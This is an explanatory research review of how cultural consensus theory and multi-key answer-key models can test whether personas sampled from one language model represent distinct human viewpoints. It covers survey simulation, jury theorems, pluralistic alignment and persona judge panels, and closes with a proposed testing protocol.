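Researchers have begun to apply cultural consensus theory to language models, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a multi-key consensus model fitted to personas sampled from a single language model. The most detailed consensus analysis pools ten language models. Another study tests personas of a single model, but it uses only four per country and checks only for one key.

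### Ten models and six wordings

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared language models with people in ten countries who had taken the World Values Survey. It used 146 questions from the survey's 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. Ten models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, answered on behalf of each country. Each model answered under six prompt wordings at temperature 0, which gave 60 rows of answers per country. Most wordings asked how someone from the country would answer. One told the model that it was a citizen taking a survey, but none described a particular person.

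For each country and domain, Pothugunta and Lalor correlated every pair of rows and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting table. Three quantities come from this:

- The variance explained is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them.
- An informant's competence is the size of their loading on the largest factor, ignoring its sign, divided by the 99th percentile of all the loadings. The informants who follow the main pattern most closely therefore score about 1.
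- The answer key is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

Ignoring the sign removes the usual safeguard against opposed camps. Suppose half of a country rates five statements 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 and the other half rates them 10, 10, 1, 1, 1. The largest factor explains all of the variance, everyone has a competence of 1, and the key is 5.5 for every statement, which nobody answered. Pothugunta and Lalor also don't report eigenvalue ratios. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study of food preferences that used the same software, AnthroTools, includes more checks. It applies the 3 to 1 threshold, counts competence estimates outside the range from 0 to 1, and measures how far the observed agreement departs from the model's predictions.

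Dividing by the 99th percentile also changes what the competence scores mean. If every informant correlates with the key at 0.3, they all score about 1, just as they would at 0.9. The scores can therefore rank informants within one table, but they don't measure how strongly a group agrees.

### How close the models came to people

In the first analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor put people and models in the same table and compared their competence. Models scored higher than the average person in some domains. Qwen2.5-VL 72B did well on economic values, ethical values and security, and GPT-OSS 120B was closest to the key on corruption and religion. In both groups of countries, people had the highest average competence in five domains: well-being, political participation, migration, social trust and social norms.

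Pothugunta and Lalor point out that a high score means a model's answers are close to the majority's pattern, not that it knows the culture better. A model that always gave a country's typical answer would outscore nearly everyone who lives there. The models' lower scores than people's in five domains are therefore more informative than their high scores, since most of the prompts asked for little more than the typical answer.

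In the second analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor fitted separate consensus models to the people and the language models. They rounded both answer keys to whole answers and counted how often the keys matched. They also calculated a variance gap, which is the variance explained among language models minus the variance explained among people. A positive gap means that the language models agreed with each other more closely than people did. The table below gives averages over five "multi-culture" and five "single-culture" countries.

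| Domain | Keys matched, multi-culture | Keys matched, single-culture | Variance gap, multi-culture | Variance gap, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.228 | +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.202 | +0.150 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.167 | +0.176 |
| Economic values | 0.28 | 0.32 | +0.139 | +0.082 |
| Migration | 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.121 | +0.085 |
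| Political culture and regimes | 0.24 | 0.49 | +0.151 | +0.040 |
| Political interest and participation | 0.49 | 0.41 | +0.071 | +0.034 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 0.61 | 0.63 | +0.042 | +0.065 |
| Social capital and trust | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.045 | −0.011 |
| Security | 0.77 | 0.37 | +0.080 | −0.071 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.101 | −0.216 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.031 | −0.305 |

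Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns. On corruption and religion, the models matched most of the human answer key but agreed with each other more than people did. On science and economic values, the models also agreed with each other, but their key differed from the human one. On well-being, the models agreed with each other less than people in single-culture countries did. The sample questions on this topic ask how often the respondent's family has gone without things such as food, medicine or shelter.

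The difference between corruption and science is partly due to the answer scales. The corruption questions have four possible answers, and an average of many answers will usually round to 2 or 3. Even two unrelated keys could therefore match about half the time. The science questions have ten possible answers. If people's average rating is 7.4 and the models' is 7.6, the averages round to 7 and 8 and count as a mismatch. On the corruption scale, averages of 1.6 and 2.4 would count as a match because both round to 2, although they are further apart.

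### How large a gap chance produces

The models' greater agreement may also be partly an artefact. The sample lists on corruption, science and well-being have only five questions each, so the largest factor must explain at least 25% of the variance whatever the answers are. Chance raises the figure further when there are few rows. If the answers were random, the largest factor would explain about 27% of the variance with 1,000 people and about 32% with 60 independent rows.

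The 60 model rows aren't independent, because each model supplies six of them. In the extreme case, each model answers at random and repeats those answers in all six wordings. The largest factor would then explain about 43% of the variance, even though no two models agreed more than chance. Compared with 1,000 people who answered at random, that is a variance gap of about +0.16. The observed gaps were +0.150 and +0.202 on science, and +0.121 and +0.228 on corruption.

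Chance probably accounts for less than this, because real people don't answer at random and the models did respond to the wording. But a gap of +0.1 on five questions is weak evidence that the models are more uniform than people. The evidence on corruption is better, because the models' key also matched people's on at least four of the five questions on average.

Even a real gap would be hard to interpret, because most of the six wordings ask the model to predict how a typical person from a country would answer. Sixty pollsters predicting how a typical Greek would answer would agree with each other more than 60 Greeks would, but this wouldn't show that the pollsters had a narrow range of opinions. To learn whether a model can express varied views within a country, researchers have to ask it to answer as a variety of people from that country.

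### The contrast between country groups

Pothugunta and Lalor divided the countries into two groups by an index of ethnic diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. The single-culture group includes Japan, Armenia, Greece, the Netherlands and Germany, and its scores range from 0.011 for Japan to 0.168 for Germany. The multi-culture group includes the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru, and its scores range from 0.491 for the United States to 0.657 for Peru.

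After correction for testing 12 domains, the single-culture and multi-culture countries differed significantly only in the variance gap on well-being (−0.305 versus −0.031). The contrasts on security and political culture were borderline. The groups did not differ significantly in how often the keys matched, although some raw differences were large. With five countries in each group, the comparison could detect only very large effects.

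The contrast on well-being may reflect wealth more than culture. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece are all high-income countries, where many people will say they never went without food, medicine or shelter. Someone who answers "never" to all five questions has no variation in their answers to correlate with anyone else's. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that perfectly uniform answers produce a consensus near 1 and make it impossible to estimate differences in competence. People in these countries may therefore seem to share a strong cultural pattern because few of them have faced these hardships.

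An ethnic index also can't show how many answer keys a country has. Ethnic groups may share a view of corruption, and an ethnically uniform country may be split by class or religion. Fitting a multi-key model to each country's human answers could test this, but Pothugunta and Lalor fitted only one key. They suggest extending the analysis to subcultures in future work and note that their rounded averages are a shortcut compared with a formal model for ordered answers.

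### Checks by wording and by model

Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis separately for each wording, with one row per model, to check whether the wording caused their results. The variance gaps changed somewhat with the wording, mainly in single-culture countries, but depended more on the domain and the group of countries.

They also analysed each model separately, with one row per wording. Larger models generally had higher variance gaps, and two of the smallest, Qwen 7B and Phi-3, often had the weakest consensus. As in a persona study, all the rows come from one model, but here they differ only in phrasing, so high agreement means that the model's answers are stable across rewordings of a question. With six rows and five questions, the largest factor would explain nearly half the variance even if the answers were random, so these analyses can compare models with each other but not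 with people.

Different language models aren't independent informants either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on tasks with known answers. A majority vote among independent voters of the same ability should have been right about 94% of the time, but the models' majority was right 72% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.06 in shuffled data that preserved the differences in difficulty between questions.

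The "two effective votes" in the title come from this correlation. Averaging n equally correlated votes is as precise as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is about 2.2 for nine votes with r = 0.39. If the errors of Pothugunta and Lalor's ten models were similarly correlated, their agreement would also provide about as much evidence as agreement between two independent informants. Language models that learned from much the same text can agree on an answer key that no human population holds.

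### Four personas of one model

The published test closest to the 200-persona example is a small part of *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses a different problem, how to bring a model's answers to moral dilemmas closer to those of people in a given country. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash.

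Dao-Sy and colleagues wrote four personas for each of 20 countries: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult, and an adult of no stated age. They based each description on the World Values Survey averages for that country and age group, using ten values such as religiosity and national pride. The model responded to 310 dilemmas as each persona, in the country's language. The researchers measured its preference between the two options from its probabilities. They presented the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option, then counted the preferred option as the persona's answer.

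They then ran the standard consensus check on each country's four personas, for two models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Median eigenvalue ratio | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Countries with a ratio above 3 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average agreement between two personas | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Dilemmas on which the four were not unanimous | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Range across countries | 1.0% to 24.2% | 0.6% to 32.9% |

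Dao-Sy and colleagues conclude that each country's personas share one coherent consensus without collapsing into a single voice. However, the eigenvalue ratio adds almost no information beyond the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 95.2% becomes 0.90 after the correction for guessing. If each persona counts as agreeing perfectly with itself, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1 + 3 × 0.90 = 3.7. The four eigenvalues add to 4, which leaves at most 0.3 for the other three, so the ratio is at least about 12 to 1 however the disagreements are arranged. Two pairs of personas that took opposite sides on every contested dilemma would still have passed the eigenvalue test.

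The agreement rates indicate how the personas split, because one dissenter among four creates three disagreeing pairs, while a two-against-two split creates four. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates imply that about three-quarters of the contested dilemmas had a single dissenter.

The personas had little reason to disagree because their descriptions were so similar. In the American panel, eight of the ten values were identical in all four descriptions. The middle-aged persona had the same values as the one with no age, the older persona was prouder of the country, and the young one was slightly less strict on contested moral issues. Their near-unanimity doesn't show whether personas as different as a churchgoing farmer and a left-wing nurse would also agree.

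Dao-Sy and colleagues also replaced each country's personas with another country's and measured the distance between the adjusted model's preferences and those of the country's people. For the smaller model, the average distance rose only from 0.356 with a country's own personas to 0.359 with those of the most dissimilar country. For the larger model, it rose from 0.395 to 0.416. A country's own personas gave a better result in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. This is consistent with personas from different countries sharing much of an answer key. However, these distances summarize hundreds of dilemmas in six averages, which could stay similar even if many individual answers changed.

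Agreement among the personas also did not predict how closely the model matched human preferences. Across the countries and six moral dimensions, the correlation between the personas' disagreement and the unadjusted model's distance from those preferences was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger.

In another test, Dao-Sy and colleagues combined the personas' answers using something close to a consensus model. They assumed that each persona's probability of sparing a group equals a shared value plus noise, and gave more weight to personas with less noise, much as the original theory gives more weight to competent informants. The weight often concentrated on a single persona because the four gave nearly identical answers, and the researchers consider the estimates unstable with so few personas.

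The consensus check uses one set of answers taken directly from the model's probabilities, so near-ties count as full disagreements, as they do at temperature 0. The size of each preference would show how many of the contested dilemmas were near-ties.

### One model's picture of 170 countries

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats countries somewhat like informants. According to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, the researchers asked eight models the same questions about each of 170 countries. The questions covered nine subjects, including food, religion and currency. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every possible answer and used the results to map which countries each model treats as similar.

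Two numbers summarize the map. The effective rank counts its distinct patterns, and the spectral gap ratio is high when countries resemble each other. Together they separate cases that a single measure of agreement would not separate. House numbering is similar across countries, so it has few patterns and high similarity, as a single answer key would produce. Currency has many patterns and little similarity. Religion has few patterns but low similarity because countries fall into separate blocks, as they would with a few answer keys. Food has many patterns, but neighbouring countries share some of them.

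For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. All eight models treated food like currency, as though each country's cuisine were unrelated to its neighbours'. The paper's proposed explanation is that the models learned national dishes as separate stereotypes. The models therefore exaggerated differences between countries in food, which fits the Pew study's finding that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

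Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version did better than its 70-billion one, and GPT-2, a much older model, always made countries look alike. The measure was better than existing ones at predicting how well a model would recommend recipes to users from unfamiliar backgrounds.

The method might also work with personas in place of countries. It currently tests factual knowledge of countries rather than opinions, and uses only English prompts and open models of up to 70 billion parameters. It counts patterns but doesn't estimate which group each informant belongs to or what that group's answers are.

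### Recognizing who knows about sport

Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues, in *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*, used consensus theory to explain how strangers judge what they have in common. They proposed that a listener treats each statement a speaker makes as an answer to a test question, and uses it to judge whether the two of them share a body of knowledge.

Researchers recorded visitors to a language museum in Washington describing a subject they knew well and one they knew little about. They used 74 transcripts about sports, 27 from experts and 47 from novices. In each of 42 trials, 64 adults and two OpenAI models from 2023 read descriptions by an expert, a novice and a third speaker, and said which of the first two the third speaker more closely resembled.

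GPT-4 was right 58% of the time, people 54% and GPT-3.5 50%, which is chance. People who said they knew more about sports did no better than the rest. People and GPT-4 did worse with children's descriptions than with adults'. GPT-4 recognized novices better than experts according to the paper's results section, but experts better than novices according to its abstract.

Trials that were easy for people also tended to be easy for GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.61. Domanski and colleagues call this a high degree of cultural consensus and consider it promising for silicon samples. But the correlation could arise because some transcripts contain obvious clues, such as a speaker mentioning that they were a college athlete. The correct answers were known, so the researchers didn't need to estimate a key from agreement, and they didn't fit a consensus model. The experiment tests whether a language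 model can recognize shared knowledge in others, not whether its own personas share a key.

### The missing analysis

*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) extends a multi-key model to study public opinion about AI, but its informants are people rather than language model personas.

Suchecki and Florès also collected suitable persona data, running each persona three times on GPT-5-mini. Researchers could fit models with one, two and more keys to one set of runs, then check whether the other two sets produce the same groups of personas. The study's 15 questions may be too few to separate similar keys, and the earlier regressions suggest that the groups would be arbitrary divisions of a continuous range. Researchers should therefore compare a model that assigns each persona to one group with one that predicts the answers directly from the persona's details.

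## Applying the test to moral and political questions

Romney and colleagues built the original consensus model for shared knowledge, such as which diseases are contagious, and doubted that it would work for questions of value. They argued that a coherent culture in which every informant has an idiosyncratic view makes no sense, because its people couldn't even agree on the meanings of words. They wrote that researchers would have to construct other kinds of models for data on preferences.

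A survey about abortion, taxes or euthanasia mostly collects preferences in this sense. Consensus analysis may still be useful, since people learn many of their moral views from others and hold them in common. But it is much less clear what an answer key to such questions would represent.

### Three meanings of a key

Suppose an analysis of 200 personas puts "agree" in the key for the statement that doctors may help terminally ill patients die. A reader could take this to mean that assisted dying is right, that some group of people thinks it is right, or that the language model tends to output "agree" for this statement.

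The method estimates the answer key its informants share. If the informants are people, the key describes what their group believes. Gürkan and Suchow call this an intersubjective truth because the group's consensus defines it, as when people agree on who their leader is. A key estimated from one language model's personas instead describes the model's default answers, and only a comparison with people can show whether any human group shares them.

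Some work, including *CAReDiO* (2025), skips this step. The paper cites consensus theory to justify treating agreement among role-playing language models as a culture's representative view. It assumes that each model knows the culture well enough and that a vote among several personas will reduce the models' biases. But a vote can reduce only errors that differ between personas, and the personas' agreement doesn't show whether their errors differ or are shared.

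Inferring what is right from a shared answer key requires further assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Many philosophers accept this assumption for at least some moral questions. Even then, agreement is good evidence of the correct answer only if the voters are right more often than wrong and judge with some independence. Personas sampled from one model have little independence, so 200 that endorse assisted dying provide almost no more evidence than a few would.

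### A separate truth for each voter

In a more general version of Condorcet's jury theorem, the correct answer can differ from voter to voter. It might be the policy that best serves a voter's interests or values, and the majority tends to choose the policy that is correct for most voters.

Suppose policy A is correct for 60% of 1,001 voters and policy B for the other 40%, and each voter has an 80% chance of recognizing which policy is correct for them. The expected vote for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so A almost certainly wins. But if the first group recognizes its correct policy only 60% of the time and the second group does so 90% of the time, the expected vote for A falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%, and the majority picks the policy that is wrong for most voters.

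In this version, the correct outcome depends on who belongs to the electorate. That is reasonable for a country, which has a settled list of voters, but a researcher decides which personas to create. If 120 religious and 80 secular personas vote on assisted dying, adding 60 more secular ones could reverse the result. A persona also has no interests of its own, so its vote is informative only if it reflects the views of the real people it describes. The earlier comparisons found only a weak match with individuals.

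Multi-key models fall between these two theorems. They assume one key per group, rather than one for everybody or one for each voter.

### How a dissenter comes to look incompetent

The word "competence" causes more trouble with moral questions than with questions about plants or diseases. Suppose ten people answer 40 agree-or-disagree questions about right and wrong. Nine share an answer key and each have a competence of 0.7. The tenth is a pacifist who has thought carefully about her views and would give the same 40 answers next month. Her answers match that key on only 24 questions.

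She gives the same answer as each of the others on about 57% of the questions, or 0.14 after the correction for guessing. The others have a competence of 0.7, and 0.14 = 0.7 × 0.2, so the method estimates her competence at 0.2, the score of somebody who knows a fifth of the key and guesses the rest. Her vote gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1.73 for each of the others. If five of the other nine agree that a war can be just and four disagree, as she does, an unweighted vote would tie five to five. The weighted vote gives a probability of 0.79 that the key's answer is "agree".

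If the pacifist had disagreed even more, matching the key on only 16 questions, her estimated competence would be −0.2. The original model rules out negative values, but putting this one into the formula for the weights would make her "disagree" count as evidence for "agree". Romney and colleagues knew that the method is very sensitive to informants who "know" incorrect answers, and thought this was probably a good feature. That may be true for the names of plants, but an abolitionist in a slaveholding town would have scored low for the same reason as the pacifist, and the score would not have shown who was right about slavery.

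The check for a single key can't detect a lone dissenter such as the pacifist, because her match rates look like those of someone who knows little of the key. Asking her the same 40 questions a second time can distinguish the two cases. Someone who knew a fifth of the key and guessed the rest would repeat about 24 answers, while the pacifist would repeat all 40.

Multi-key models partly solve this problem. They can assign the pacifist to a separate key and give her a high competence in it, but only if enough other informants share that key. In a persona study, the researcher can generate more personas like her. Finding two keys doesn't establish which one anybody should act on. To avoid misunderstanding, researchers who study values could report "closeness to the group's key" instead of competence.

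### Which kinds of pluralism a single key would refute

People who want a language model to be pluralistic may want different things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
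- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a given perspective, such as that of a group or a school of thought, when the prompt specifies it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

If all personas share one answer key but the people they describe disagree, those descriptions don't steer the model on those questions. Other methods might still steer it, such as a prompt that states the person's values or asks for a utilitarian's answer. If the people agree, a single key represents them accurately.

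A model with a single answer key can still be distributionally pluralistic as Sorensen and colleagues define it, because they compare the model with the population one prompt at a time. Sampling noise alone can make its answers match the population's percentages on every question. The model would fail a stricter standard that also required answers to correlate across questions as they do in people. For example, people who oppose abortion tend to oppose euthanasia too.

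The test mostly doesn't cover Overton pluralism, which concerns long answers that set out several views, because personas choose one option from a list. A model could have a single answer key on assisted dying and still write a fair summary of the debate. Similarly, in experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o estimated the public's answers better than its personas reproduced them.

Results from Sorensen and colleagues give some reason to expect narrow defaults. They compared models from three families (Llama, Gemma and GPT-3), all from 2024 or earlier, before and after the training that makes them helpful and safe. In every comparison, that training moved the models' answers to international survey questions further from Americans' answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

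Finding several keys doesn't establish any of these forms of pluralism either. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A language model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right. A multi-key model fitted to its personas might well find two keys, each assigned to the wrong group.

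### A protocol

The following steps combine the checks from the earlier sections. The researcher should decide in advance which comparisons will count as success.

1. Write at least 40 questions on one subject, and offer every answer that people commonly give. Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents can't choose a viewpoint that nobody put on the list. Include questions on which the groups of interest are known to disagree and others on which they agree.
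2. Build the personas from records of real people. Include several dozen from each group that matters, and some who share the same main attributes.
3. Run each persona about ten times, with a fresh call for every question. Randomize the order of the options and the direction of the statement each time.
4. Run controls with no persona, with shuffled details, and with unrelated text of the same length.
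5. Collect answers to the same questions from the people behind the personas, or from others who fit the descriptions. If possible, question them twice.
6. Check for a single key, using one run of each persona. Compare the eigenvalues with those of data simulated from one key, look for negative loadings, and repeat the check without the questions that nearly everyone answers alike.
7. Use all the runs to calculate the corrected correlation for each pair of personas, and give the average with a resampling interval.
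8. Fit models with one, two and more keys to one run, and see whether the other runs produce the same groups. Compare the result with a model that predicts answers directly from the persona's details, because a few stereotyped cues can look like several keys.
9. Fit the same models to the people's answers and compare the two sets of keys, question by question.

The last step works better with people and personas in separate tables, which is how Pothugunta and Lalor compared the two answer keys. In a joint table of 200 personas and 50 people, the personas could determine the key used to score everyone because they outnumber the people.

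A good match with people also needs a control. Dao-Sy and colleagues compared their adjusted models' preferences with those of people from the matching country, then with those of people from randomly assigned countries. For the two models they tested, the match was no closer with the right country than with the random ones. In another check, they made the unadjusted models less confident, by an amount chosen using the human answers. This alone brought four of seven models closer to people than the full persona method did. So personas can improve the match with people without capturing anything specific to the group they describe.

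### What each result permits

The table lists the main patterns that the protocol can produce. "People" here means people who fit the personas' descriptions.

| Result | Claim it permits | Claim it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Personas and controls share one key | The model has default answers to these questions | The public agrees on these answers |
| Personas share one key, people have several | These descriptions don't steer the model on these questions | The model has no information about the other views |
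| Personas and people share the same key | The personas reproduce a view that these people share | The view is right |
| Personas have several keys, but not the same ones as people | The descriptions change the answers | The personas represent the groups they describe |
| Each group of personas has the same key as the matching people | The model can adopt these groups' typical views | The personas vary within groups as people do |
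| Corrected correlations differ by degrees, without clear groups | The answers depend on details in the prompts | The model has a certain number of viewpoints |
| Percentages match, but the links between answers don't | The estimates for these single questions are accurate | The simulation shows who holds which combination of views |
| The interval for the corrected correlation is very wide | None until there are more questions or runs | The personas share a key, or don't |

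Claims about whether personas share an answer key apply only to the model version, wording and questions that the researcher tested. For example, a model's personas might share one key for questions about torture but use several for questions about taxation.

### A simulated opinion poll

Suppose a campaign group simulates a poll with 80 churchgoing and 120 secular personas, matching the real mix in the population. Eight of the churchgoers (10%) and all of the secular personas agree that assisted dying should be legal, so the result is 128 out of 200, or 64%. In a real survey, 40% of churchgoers and 80% of secular people agree, which also comes to 64%.

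The total is exactly right, and the personas clearly don't share one key on this question, but they exaggerate both groups' views. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether adding a persona brings the model closer to the people the persona describes. Suppose the model agrees 70% of the time when the prompt has no persona.

| | Real people who agree | Personas who agree | Error without a persona | Error with a persona |
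|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Secular people | 80% | 100% | 10 points | 20 points |

The churchgoer description moves the answers by 60 points but leaves the error for churchgoers as large as before, and the secular description doubles the error for secular people. The campaign group can claim that religion changes the model's answers, but it can't use the simulation to describe what churchgoers think or to predict how overall support would change if the population became more secular. If the secular share of the population rose from 60% to 80% and each group kept its views, real support would rise to 72%, but the simulation would predict 82%.

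If the personas had instead shared one key, the group would have even less to report, because any breakdown by religion would be noise.

### A panel of persona judges

Companies and researchers now often use language models as judges of other models' output. Some give the judges personas, hoping that a panel will reflect the range of human opinion. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) argues that one judge can't represent disagreement, because it reduces all raters' viewpoints to a single score. Its panel of personas, which rates user interfaces, came much closer to human ratings than a single quick judgement did.

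A single judge is less limited than this suggests, since a researcher can read the model's probability for every possible grade instead of taking one score. The panel's personas also deliberate before the method combines their ratings, which may improve the ratings but breaks local independence. A test for separate keys should therefore use ratings from before the discussion.

Whether a persona should change a model's verdict depends on what the model is judging. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave its best small models six personas, including a strict judge and a lenient one, and had them mark answers to maths, science and reasoning questions. Accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. This stability is good for marking maths, which has a real answer key, but it would be a failure if the judges were supposed to represent different people's views on what is offensive.

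Personas may have little effect on a model's judgments, even where opinions differ. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), models judged how relevant search results were, and for most models the personas' verdicts stayed close to those from a standard prompt. Where personas did change the verdicts, the changes didn't consistently bring them closer to human verdicts.

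Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on whose views persona judges reproduce. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, they tested 23 open models on 7,210 texts that people of known gender, age, race and education had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. For each text, they compared each model's probabilities for the five possible grades with the grades each group gave. With no persona, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding a persona tended to move them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A persona judge for a minority group may therefore represent that group less well than the same model without a persona.

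One example shows how a persona can hide disagreement within a group. Four women rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B judged the comment as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the two highest grades. Four men's ratings had the same average as the women's but clustered around the middle, so comparing averages would have missed the difference between the groups.

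A judge's persona can also include the person's own past ratings. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compared this with a control in which the model saw other people's ratings. Given eight examples of harmlessness ratings, the model predicted a person's other ratings correctly 50.1% of the time when the examples were the person's own and 46.0% of the time when they were other people's. With only one example, using the person's own rating gave no advantage. The individual differences the model captured therefore seem real but small. On a slightly different set of ratings, always guessing the person's most common rating did about as well as the model (50.2% compared with 49.0%). The majority label of three human raters was right 79.8% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the person's own rating counted towards the majority.

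To apply the protocol to a panel, the researcher treats each persona judge as a row and each graded answer as a column. All the judges will agree about the answers that are plainly good or bad, so the researcher should repeat the analysis on the answers that divide human raters. If the judges share one key, the panel should count as one judge, however many personas it contains.

Weighting the judges differently won't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested accuracy weights and Dawid and Skene's model on a panel of nine different language models. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

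If the panel has several keys that match those of real groups, somebody still has to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose three groups rate one chatbot reply 5, 5 and 1 for acceptability, and another 3, 3 and 3. The first reply has the higher average (3.7 compared with 3), but the second is better for the least satisfied group. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that model each panel member separately and use an explicit rule to combine the ratings. The rule can range from a plain average to one that counts only the worst-off member's rating. Weighting the judges by competence would make this choice implicitly, in favour of those closest to the majority.

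### Two checks that need no large human survey

Collecting matched human answers is the most expensive part of the protocol. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) offers two checks for whether a simulation is worth that expense. The paper tries both checks on models up to GPT-5-mini. The models used a six-point scale to rate how harmful 160 claims were to specific groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

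The first check is for logical consistency. If men's average rating of a claim is 2 and women's is 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. The weak version of the check requires the average person's rating to fall between men's and women's on most claims. The strong version requires one fixed mix of men and women to explain the average person's ratings on every claim in a topic. Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt that Neumann and colleagues tested, only 12 passed the weak version with a threshold of 80% of claims, and 19 passed the strong version.

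They conclude that the simulated opinions have fundamental logical flaws. That may be so, but a model with a single key would also fail the weak version. If all three personas have the same underlying average, only noise separates their ratings, and the average person will fall in the middle about a third of the time. Such a model would probably pass the strong version with any mix of men and women, since every mix predicts the same rating. One model, Titan, passed the strong version this way on two topics. It would therefore help to measure the gap between the men's and women's ratings before interpreting either result.

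The second check compares the gap with what informed people expect. Men and women should differ in how harmful they rate claims about abortion, but not obvious claims such as "A circle is round." None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put women's ratings 3.42 points above men's on abortion and 0.45 points above on the obvious claims. GPT-4 had gaps of 0.07 and 0.00, as we would expect if its male and female personas shared a key. The six models other than the GPT-3.5 versions all showed a smaller gender gap on abortion than a small human survey did, by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

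This second check is a low-effort way to look for a single key across two groups, as long as the researcher examines the claims one by one. If women rate some claims as more harmful than men do and others as less harmful, the differences can cancel out in a topic's average.

A model that passes one check may not pass the other. When Neumann and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5 model further on human ratings of 40 claims, it met the expectations on every topic they tested. But it passed only 19% of the weak consistency tests, compared with 44% for the same model with ordinary persona prompts.

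Both checks use group averages, so they can't show whether the simulated women have one key or several. The repeated runs and multi-key models can, and they don't need human answers either. But those methods can't show whether a difference between personas is plausible. If a model's simulated men and women disagreed about the shape of a circle, the methods would find two keys without showing that anything was wrong.
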